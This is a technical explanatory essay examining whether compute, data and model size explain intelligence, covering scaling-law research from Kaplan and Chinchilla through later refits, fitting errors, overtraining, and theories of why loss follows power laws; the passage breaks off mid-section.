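# Compute and data as drivers of intelligence in AI systems and in brains

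## The claim that intelligence comes from scale, and the terms it uses

The scale of an AI system means the amount of computation used to train it (called "compute"), the amount of data it learns from, and the size of the model. Developers have greatly increased all three since the early 2010s, and AI systems have become far more capable over the same period. Many people infer that intelligence comes mainly from scale. Some apply the same reasoning to animals and think that humans are smarter than monkeys because they have bigger brains of much the same kind.

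The claim that intelligence comes from scale has a weak, a moderate and a strong form, and writers often shift between them. In the weak form, scale predicts capability, so anyone who knows how much compute and data went into a system can estimate how well it will perform. In the moderate form, scale causes capability, so adding compute and data while keeping everything else fixed improves the system. In the strong form, scale explains intelligence, so the amounts of compute and data account for where the ability comes from and why one system or animal has more of it than another.

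Piano lessons show the difference between predicting, causing and explaining a skill. Suppose the number of lessons each child in a town has had predicts how well the child plays. The lessons may have had no effect, since musical parents buy more lessons and also keep a piano at home. To find out, someone would have to give extra lessons to randomly chosen children and see whether they came to play better than the rest. If they did, lessons would cause skill, but the number of lessons still would not explain it. We would not know from the number what changed in the child's hands and hearing, why an hour with one teacher teaches as much as five with another, or why a dog present at every lesson cannot learn to play.

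AI has the same gaps. The largest models tend to be the newest and to come from the laboratories with the most engineers, so size would predict capability even if better methods caused all the improvement.

### Models, training and brains

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and training is the process that sets them.

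A language model is a neural network that processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this over a very large body of text.

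Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and the loss is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A model that always gives the true next token a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, and at one eighth the loss is 3 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the loss in bits, so a loss of 3 bits is a perplexity of 8, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. "Log-perplexity" and "cross-entropy" are other names for loss. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020) gives example losses per character instead of per token: 8 bits for a predictor with no information about the text, about 5 for one that matches the frequencies of letters and spaces, and roughly 0.7 for people guessing the next character.

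After pretraining, models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and training adjusts them towards the attempts that score well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post for the AI company Anthropic, lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills models learn at this stage. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which matters whenever someone uses loss as a proxy for ability.

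The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Pretraining takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to change the parameter. So:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Branwen gives its training compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for 24 hours). That is about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and dividing by six times the parameter count gives about 300 billion tokens. The formula doesn't count inference compute, which a trained model uses each time it answers, and uses more of when it reasons for longer.

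A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out an electrical pulse when those signals are strong enough. A synapse is a junction through which one neuron affects another. Learning changes the strength of synapses, so they are the closest thing in a brain to a model's parameters, though the likeness is loose. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), Branwen cites an "extremely loosely estimated" 100 trillion parameters for the human brain and adds that a single one may be worth thousands of a model's. The cortex, the folded outer sheet of a mammal's brain, handles much of perception, planning and language.

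### Capability and intelligence

Capability means what a system can do, measured by its success on tasks. Intelligence is harder to define, but here it means capability across a wide range of tasks, including ones new to the system. Neither has an agreed unit like the FLOP for computation. Psychologists score an IQ test by comparing a person with other people, so an IQ point has no clear meaning for a crow or a language model.

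Even success on a single task depends on how the tester prompts the model. The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, discussed the original tests of GPT-3, in which OpenAI's researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt and let the model continue. On most tasks, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had been trained further on each task. In nost's view, no amount of testing by prompt could settle whether GPT-3 could do far more than the tests showed or the extra size had helped very little.

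The Epoch Capabilities Index works around the lack of a unit by combining a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score, though its points have meaning only relative to the benchmarks and models used to calculate it. Another option is to use loss itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which is calculated from loss. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the proposal but objected that perplexity doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining, and that the figures depend on how a developer splits text into tokens and which text is used for the test.

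The two measures can diverge. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 and 149 for them and credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared reasoning models whose parameters are public. At equal perplexity, their scores on the Epoch index rose over time at 52% of the rate at which the best of these models improved (95% interval, 35% to 75%). Direct testing is not getting easier either. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), at the evaluation group METR, state in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

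Defining intelligence in terms of compute avoids the problem. In the 2024 essay, Branwen writes that "intelligence is sufficient compute applied to search over programs" that predict or optimize. Under that definition, scale explains intelligence automatically, and no experiment could count against the claim. The claim is worth testing only if researchers measure ability and scale separately.

### Where the idea comes from

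The claim is older than language models, and early versions covered both animals and machines. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, ranked nervous systems by neuron count: a hundred neurons for most animals that stay in one place, a thousand for slugs and worms, a million for the fast but stereotyped behaviour of a bee, a billion for vision that forms images, and a hundred billion for anything close to human intelligence. The top figure is hard to reconcile with the crows and ravens that Moravec praises a page earlier, whose brains are tiny. Moravec estimated that the computers of the day were about a million times less powerful than an intelligent nervous system, and blamed that gap for the field's disappointing progress. He drew a comparison with early aircraft, writing that "With enough power anything will fly", while designers without enough engine power struggled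 for every refinement.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is a reply dated that same month. It is among the computer files of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, and is presumably his. The writer doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and thought that existing computers could already reach it if programmed well enough. But he allowed that the shortest path might include Moravec's million-fold increase. McCarthy was Moravec's adviser, and in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) Moravec recalls him joking that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

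The version of this claim that most AI researchers now know comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation beat methods that build in human knowledge, "and by a large margin". The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, combined with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods that did much more computation beat entries that used knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, networks that learn from data displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

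Sutton's reason is that the cost of a unit of computation falls exponentially, so methods that can use more computation keep improving, while built-in knowledge helps at first but later hinders progress. This is advice about which methods to pursue, and in each of his cases someone first had to find a method that could use the extra computation. He also thinks it is hopeless to look for simple accounts of what minds contain, because the world they deal with is endlessly complex. In his view, researchers should build only the procedures that discover those contents, and he names search and learning as the two that seem to scale without limit.

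After GPT-3, this advice became a hypothesis about intelligence itself. The model was 117 times larger than its predecessor GPT-2 and used much the same design. Its loss was close to what earlier formulas had predicted, and it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, which nobody had designed it to do. Branwen's essay, published within days, sets out what he calls the strong scaling hypothesis. It holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. He counted Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, among the believers. He attributed a weak scaling hypothesis to the rival laboratory DeepMind. On this view, researchers still have to invent the right algorithms one brain function at a time, although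 they can then scale each one up.

Branwen supported the strong version by arguing that human brains look much like enlarged primate brains, a view the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel had defended in 2012.

### The argument and who disputes it

Put together, the case runs from language models to brains in five steps:

1. More compute and more data lower a model's loss by predictable amounts.
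2. Lower loss brings more capability.
3. Compute and data, and not better methods, account for most of the progress in AI.
4. Brains show the same relation between scale and ability.
5. So scale explains intelligence.

The conclusion is stronger than any of the claims above it in the list. A person could accept all of those claims about models and brains and still deny that scale explains intelligence.

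Branwen comes closest to defending the whole claim. He links loss to capability by arguing that human writing carries traces of logic, causation and other people's motives, so a model that keeps improving its predictions must eventually capture these too. He admits that this long seemed to him like a magic trick, until GPT-3 changed his mind. Pachocki defends the same link today. He thinks the many techniques of modern AI are mostly ways of "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He can hold this view without accepting the claim about methods, because a better training method can also produce a better predictor.

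nost accepted that loss would go on falling, and even that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of all human abilities. He rejected the idea that affordable reductions in loss would make models noticeably smarter. The abilities people care about might all lie in the last sliver of loss, out of reach of any realistic budget. From this he forecast that larger models would only sharpen what small ones could already do, and the forecast failed: Lorica notes that advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity have accompanied the falling loss. The question of the exchange rate has outlived it, though. When OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level.

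Several writers dispute the claim that methods matter less than compute and data. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training done after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. Those stages also use compute, so his reading is stronger evidence against pretraining as the source of progress than against compute. A writer for the economics site Econlib argued in early 2026 that Sutton was right about the direction but that "Scaling alone is not enough," because energy and data are limited and earlier designs did not become GPT-4 just by training on more data. A reader, Brent Buckner, replied under the article that asking for better learning algorithms is "in no way a refutation" of Sutton. Buckner has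 a point, since Sutton recommends looking for better general methods.

Branwen himself raises some of the sharpest objections about brains. In a 2024 essay, he calls the scaling view broadly correct but lists what it leaves unexplained. People seem to learn from far less data than language models do. Brain volume has a real but surprisingly small effect on ability among people, and chimpanzees, whose brains are less than a third the size of ours, often seem to him to rival some humans in ingenuity.

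## How prediction error falls as models, data and compute grow

A scaling law is a curve fitted to the results of many training runs. Researchers train models with different numbers of parameters, training tokens or both, and keep the rest of the method as constant as they can. They measure each model's loss, fit a formula to the results, and use it to estimate the loss of a model that nobody has trained yet. Developers rely on these estimates to choose the size of a large run because it costs too much to repeat.

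These runs are experiments because the researchers set the sizes themselves. If loss falls when only the amount of text changes, the extra text and the compute used to train on it caused the drop. This is good evidence that scale lowers prediction error, but it doesn't yet show that scale improves success on tasks.

### The 2020 measurements

Most later work starts from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained Transformers, the network design that GPT-3 also uses. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. The team trained them on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

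With N for parameters and D for training tokens, the team found:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, when there is plenty of data

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, when the model is large enough

These are power laws, so multiplying the input by a given factor multiplies the loss by a fixed factor, whatever the input's starting size. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. A similar law for compute has an exponent of 0.050, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and the team saw no sign of the lines bending.

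The shape of the network mattered much less. A model with six very wide layers had a loss within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers and about as many parameters. That result did a lot to popularize the view that scale matters more than design, although the comparison was only between Transformers.

The team also worked out how to use a fixed compute budget. They concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger and use less than twice as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Developers took the advice, and the models that followed GPT-3 were larger but used no more text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on slightly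 fewer tokens.

### Chinchilla and the loss formula

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data.

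"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" first estimated the best model size for each compute budget by training models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time each and noting which had the lowest loss at every level of compute. It then fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. A model that is too small for its budget cannot make use of all the text, and one that is too large sees too little of it, so the loss at each budget is lowest at a size in between. With both methods, the best size grew roughly as the square root of compute, which means parameters and tokens should grow equally fast.

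For the third estimate, they fitted one formula to all the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It is above zero because even a perfect predictor could not know which of several reasonable words a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Together they make up the reducible loss, which scale can remove. The exponents α and β set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

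The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the second term by 21%, and doubling the data cuts the third by 18%. Losses are in nats, which use natural logarithms and equal about 1.44 bits each. The estimate of E implies that even a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of about 5.4.

The formula can compare Gopher with Chinchilla, the model that the team trained to test its conclusion:

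| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6 × N × D) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Loss from limited size, A/N^α | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from limited data, B/D^β | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Most of Gopher's reducible loss comes from having too little training data. With these constants, even an infinitely large model trained on the same 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.94, no better than Chinchilla's.

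Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of test text, and scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. It did better in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that the comparison of losses might overstate Chinchilla's advantage, since it was trained on four times as much text and was therefore more likely to have seen some of the test passages. Chinchilla also used a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. A smaller test at 10²¹ FLOP was better controlled. It compared a model of the size that the team's own analysis recommended (2.8 billion parameters) with one of roughly the size that the 2020 laws recommended (4.7 billion). Both models had the same proportions and used the same compute, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss.

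Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and about the same training compute. This result fits better with the claim that compute and data drive performance than with the claim that parameter count does. Compute alone did not determine the outcome, however, because developers had been using it inefficiently, training models that were too large on too little data.

### How to split a compute budget

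For developers, as Weng, in *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning*, points out, the main use of a scaling law is to decide how much compute to put into model size and how much into data. With the formula this takes a few lines of calculus. Training compute is C = 6ND, so choosing N also fixes D = C/(6N), and the reducible loss becomes

A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

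α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At the best split, then, a 1% increase in parameters would lower the loss by exactly as much as a 1% increase in tokens. For Gopher the left side is about 0.018 and the right side 0.070, so extra data would have been worth four times as much as extra size. Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

With the published constants, the exponents are 0.45 for parameters and 0.55 for tokens, so with ten times the compute, the model should be 2.8 times larger and trained on 3.5 times as much text. This third estimate favours data slightly more than the other two because of an error that was discovered later.

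### Diminishing returns

Substituting the best N and D back into the formula shows how the reducible loss falls when a developer always splits compute well:

L − E is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or about C^−0.154

Increasing compute tenfold cuts the reducible loss by about 30% (10^−0.154 ≈ 0.70). Halving it takes roughly 90 times the compute. At Gopher's compute budget, the best split between model size and data gives a total loss of about 1.93. Ten times that compute lowers the total loss to 1.86, and a hundred times lowers it to 1.81.

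Each equal improvement in loss therefore takes more compute than the last, and a developer who could only add compute would soon find the next improvement very expensive. But the formula has no point at which more compute stops reducing loss. Every tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the remaining reducible loss, so if compute grows exponentially, the reducible loss shrinks exponentially too.

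The fall in total loss from 1.93 to 1.86 is less than 4%, but this percentage is a poor measure of the gain in ability. Kaplan and colleagues imagined adding a string of random tokens to every text. This would raise every model's loss by a constant and so shrink each percentage improvement, but the models would predict the real text just as well as before. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance from the noise floor is more meaningful, and that even a small decrease in it might mean a large improvement in quality.

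The 30% figure also assumes that methods stay the same. A better optimizer or cleaner text changes the constants in the formula, so that reaching the same loss takes less compute. Lu (2026) argues in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* that compute in the formula is an abstract count of operations, and that the practical burden of the next improvement also depends on how efficiently a developer can carry them out. Progress can therefore remain steady despite diminishing returns, as long as that efficiency keeps rising.

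### Why the two studies disagreed

Exponents of 0.73 and 0.50 for model size lead to models of very different sizes after a few tenfold increases in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between the exponents to the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a training run. The 2020 team had used one long schedule for every model and measured losses partway through, when the learning rate was still high, which made short runs look worse than they could have been.

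It was a reasonable guess, but Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found that it explains little. They recreated the 2020 setup with models of 5 to 901 million parameters and then corrected one feature after another, over 900 runs in all. The exponent for the best model size changed as follows on one of their two datasets:

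| Setup | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| 2020 setup recreated | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute used by the output layer | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Learning rate lowered on a schedule to suit each run | 0.57 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each model size, constant learning rate | 0.50 |

(The 2020 team's raw figure was 0.88, which they had corrected to 0.73 to allow for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments.)

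Warm-up is the start of a training run, when the learning rate rises from near zero. The 2020 warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. This was longer than the best length for the smallest models' entire runs, so those models needed extra text just to get past it. The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against the original explanation, because the experiment there matched Chinchilla's exponent without lowering the learning rate.

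Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the disagreement to the embedding parameters, which the 2020 team left out. The embedding table grows in proportion to a network's width, while the rest of the network grows roughly with the cube of the width. They estimate that the table holds half the parameters of a 20-million-parameter model and a negligible share of those in a very large one. Leaving it out makes small models look much smaller than they are but barely changes the count for large ones, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does. To test this, they removed the embedding parameters from the Chinchilla formula and simulated models in the 2020 size range, which gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78, depending on the constants used. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 counting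 all parameters and 0.74 leaving out the embeddings.

The two explanations overlap because both rely on parts of small models that the 2020 team did not count. They differ on how much warm-up and tuning explain. The stepwise experiment deserves more weight here because it covers models up to almost a billion parameters, while Pearce and Song's tiny models had fewer than five million. The 0.50 holds under either explanation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives an older explanation, attributing the 2020 result to extrapolation from runs that had not converged, meaning that their loss was still falling. This can't fully explain the result, because the Chinchilla runs did not converge either.

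### The refit of the Chinchilla constants

Chinchilla's own numbers contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a figure in the paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. When they fitted the same formula to these points, they got noticeably different constants:

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

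Besiroglu and colleagues had been suspicious of the DeepMind team's original fit because it was too precise. It put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455. They calculated that an interval this narrow would take about 600,000 training runs, and the DeepMind team had probably done fewer than 500. One of that team's lead members later confirmed that the fitting program had averaged errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and the resulting small values made it stop before it had found the best constants. Rounding added to the error, because printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

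The original constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although the team trained Chinchilla on about 20. The refitted formula gives about 20, which agrees with the other two estimates. The correction therefore strengthens the advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports it.

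Two fits that predict similar losses for existing models can differ much more in their estimates of how much loss scale can still remove. The refit puts Chinchilla's predicted loss at 1.97, close to the earlier 1.94, but raises the floor from 1.69 to 1.82. This reduces Chinchilla's reducible loss by more than a third, from 0.25 to 0.16. Ten times the compute now removes 34% of that remainder, slightly more than before. An infinitely large model trained on Gopher's data would have a predicted loss of 1.95, narrowly better than Chinchilla's, reversing the earlier prediction.

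### Why developers train past the optimum

Training on twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but this ratio ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. That matters to a company that serves a model to millions of people. Processing a token takes about a third as much compute in use as in training, so once a model has processed more than three times as many tokens in use as it did in training, running it has taken more compute than training it. A smaller model needs less compute for each token it processes in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes models far above the 20-to-1 ratio as deliberately overtrained for this reason.

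The blog post *LLM scaling laws and the $680 billion question* gives a ratio of 1,875 tokens per parameter for Llama 3 8B, a model that Meta released in 2024. That is 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, or about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, only slightly more compute than Chinchilla used. If the Chinchilla formula held at such an extreme ratio, a model of this kind would have a loss 0.01 higher than Chinchilla's with the published constants, or 0.05 higher with the refitted ones. In exchange it would need about a ninth of the compute for every token it processes. (Llama 3's actual loss would differ, since Meta used other text and newer methods.)

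For a given amount of training compute, prediction error rises only slightly when a model is somewhat smaller than the best size, so training a smaller model on more text is worthwhile. This practice also makes parameter count a poor guide to how much compute went into a present-day model. It requires extra text, and the formula assumes that nearly all of that text is new to the model.

### Fitting errors and forecasts beyond the data

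The most common mistake in fitting a scaling law is to leave out E, the floor on the loss set by the unpredictable part of the text. The 2020 laws left it out, and so treated all of the loss as if scale could remove it. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that this omission can easily make exponents look less than half as large as they are. The omission also explains part of the gap between the published compute exponents, 0.057 in 2020 and 0.178 for the refitted Chinchilla formula, because the first describes the total loss and the second only the reducible part.

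Leaving out the floor hardly matters for models near the middle of the fitted range, but it does matter further out. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted laws to the five smallest models of Pythia, a family of open models, and used them to forecast the three largest. At 12 billion parameters, the law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low. Adding a floor cut the average error on one test from 22% to about 6%, or to 10% for versions trained on text without duplicates.

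Even when a formula has the right form, its constants may be poorly determined. In the refit above, the standard error on B was 1,293 for an estimate of 2,085. A larger B together with a larger β can fit the same runs almost equally well, and the two fits give noticeably different predictions only at scales that nobody has tested. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 studies of scaling and found that most omit details needed to reproduce the fit. However, with rigorous tuning, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) recovered scaling laws from models of only a few million parameters, though it advises care in extending them.

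Forecasts become less certain the further they extend beyond the fitted range. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that a small error in the exponent adds to the forecast error with each further tenfold increase in compute, and that an uncertain floor adds more. In *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula's errors on a collection of runs called Farseer were about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it.

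Small training runs can accurately predict the loss of much larger models, but the accuracy depends on the forecasting method. *Predict before you train* (2026) used runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on particle-physics data to forecast the loss of five models trained with up to 113 times as much compute, and all five landed within 1% of the forecast. The Delphi project, described in *Meta Models* (2026), provides a harder test in language. Its fitted runs went up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and its largest test run used 333 times as much compute. Over seven test runs, the Delphi team's own forecast missed by 0.018 nats on average, while a plain Chinchilla-type formula fitted to the same small runs missed by 0.149. The formula's error is larger than the benefit of ten times more compute at 10²² FLOP, which is about 0.13 nats according to the original Chinchilla constants.

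There are also signs that the curves bend. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that small and large models gave different projections, and thought that their analysis might still overestimate the best model size for very large budgets. Kaplan and colleagues showed that their own laws had to fail. Under their advice on how to divide compute between model size and data, data grows so slowly that the loss predicted from compute eventually drops below the lowest loss possible with that much data. They estimated that this would happen at around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, announced four months later, used more than a third of that compute. Chinchilla used about two-thirds of it, but avoided the problem by dividing its compute differently.

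All these forecasts concern the kind of text that the models trained on. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) stresses that the laws only relate parameters and the amount of one fixed mixture of data to loss on that mixture. A developer who changes the mixture needs new constants. Better data may also change the best split between parameters and tokens, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which higher-quality text favoured fewer tokens per parameter.

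The constants come from fitting data, not from any theory of language or learning. Hoffmann and colleagues gave reasons for having three terms and pointed to simpler settings where theory suggests exponents of one half, but they measured 0.34 and 0.28. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law may summarize behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism.

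## Why the curves are power laws

Whether we can learn anything about brains from scaling laws depends on where the laws' slope comes from. If it comes from the structure of text, or of the world that people write about, any good learner, including a brain, should improve with more data at about the same rate. But if it comes from how Transformers work, a brain could follow a quite different curve.

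A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and its exponent sets the slope. In B/D^β, the extra loss from limited data, the exponent is β and the coefficient B sets the height of the line. Two learners with the same slope can still need very different amounts of data to reach the same loss. If the exponent is one third, a learner with half the coefficient needs an eighth of the data.

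### Filling in a surface

The oldest account here treats learning as a kind of curve fitting. A photograph consists of thousands of numbers, but photographs of one face turning left, right, up and down vary in only two ways. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) therefore treats data as points on a surface with a modest number of dimensions, d, and the network has to describe that surface.

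Suppose the network cuts this surface into small cubes with sides of length s and fits a flat patch inside each. Halving s takes 2^d times as many patches. If the number of patches grows in proportion to the parameters N, then s shrinks as N^(−1/d). A flat patch misses a smoothly curving function by an amount proportional to s², and the loss depends on the square of the miss, so

reducible loss ∝ s⁴ ∝ N^(−4/d)

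With 4 dimensions, doubling the parameters halves the reducible loss. With 40 dimensions it removes only 7%.

To test this, Sharma and Kaplan trained small networks to imitate randomly generated "teacher" networks that responded to between 2 and 19 inputs. They estimated d separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in the trained networks' internal activity, and the exponents were close to 4/d. Results from simple classifiers of small photographs also fitted the prediction.

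For language, the exponent did not match 4/d, where d is the number of dimensions. The 2020 exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but a GPT-2 model's activity had at least 90. The theory permits this because 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent, and data with special structure can be easier to learn. But a limit this loose predicts little. The mismatch is even larger for exponents that account for the floor on the loss, since Chinchilla's 0.34 would correspond to only 12 dimensions.

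On this account, the slope depends mostly on the data. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) extends the argument from model size to dataset size. It also reports that merging image categories into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, so the images seem to matter more than the labels. A different learner would get a steeper slope only by describing the same data with fewer dimensions.

### Skills in order of use

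Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start instead from how often each piece of knowledge is needed. They assume that knowledge comes in separate pieces, such as a fact or the ability to continue a series of numbers, and that a network either has a piece or lacks it. In their model, how often each piece helps with prediction follows a version of Zipf's law. Under Zipf's law, a text's second most common word appears about half as often as the first, and the third about a third as often. In the model, the *k*th most useful piece is needed with a probability proportional to 1/k^(α+1).

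If a network learns the most frequent skills first, and every skill removes the same amount of error whenever it is needed, then the error left after *n* skills is the combined frequency of all the skills it hasn't learned. That sum is roughly proportional to n^(−α). Here is the share of the original reducible error that remains for three values of α:

| Skills learned | α = 1 | α = 0.34 | α = 0.083 |
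|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 37% | 78% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 17% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 8% | 54% |

With α = 1, the second skill comes up a quarter as often as the first and the third a ninth as often, so a few skills account for nearly all occurrences. The middle column uses Chinchilla's exponent for model size. The last column uses the exponent that Michaud and colleagues measured for the Pythia models. Rare skills matter so much there that the first 10 skills remove almost as much error as the next 990. Within each column, each tenfold increase in the number of skills learned cuts the remaining error by about the same factor, as in any power law.

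The model assumes that each skill takes up the same number of parameters, which gives an exponent of α for network size. It also assumes that a network needs a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it, which gives an exponent of α/(α+1) for data, smaller than α.

A small network trained on 500 artificial subtasks behaved as the model predicts. It learned each subtask abruptly, but the total loss fell smoothly because it averaged over many such jumps. In real language models, the loss on most tokens fell gradually over several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues concede that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns can be treated as separate pieces.

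They also looked for the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that depended on similar parameters. The group sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, compared with the expected −1.08. They estimated an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result would fit any α from about 0.04 to 0.44. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* refitted the same Pythia losses with a floor and got nearly twice the exponent, which would move the expected slope to around −1.16, a little closer to the measurement.

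The prediction for data is less accurate. Given the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 for model size, the predicted exponent for data is 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37. The exponent for data was also larger than the exponent for model size in the 2020 measurements.

If frequency of use sets the slope, the explanation could extend beyond language. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found the same kind of frequency pattern in the board positions of AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself. But the explanation assumes that a learner meets each skill only as often as it happens to come up, which isn't true of a pianist who spends an afternoon practicing one difficult bar.

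### Slopes calculated from text

Neither of these theories had predicted the exponent of a real language model from its training text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, did so for the data exponent, using two properties of the text. One is how fast the next token becomes easier to predict as the reader sees more of the preceding text: with *n* earlier tokens visible, the remaining avoidable uncertainty falls as n^(−γ). The other is how fast the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, which it does as n^(−β). (This β is a property of the text and differs from the exponent in the loss formula.)

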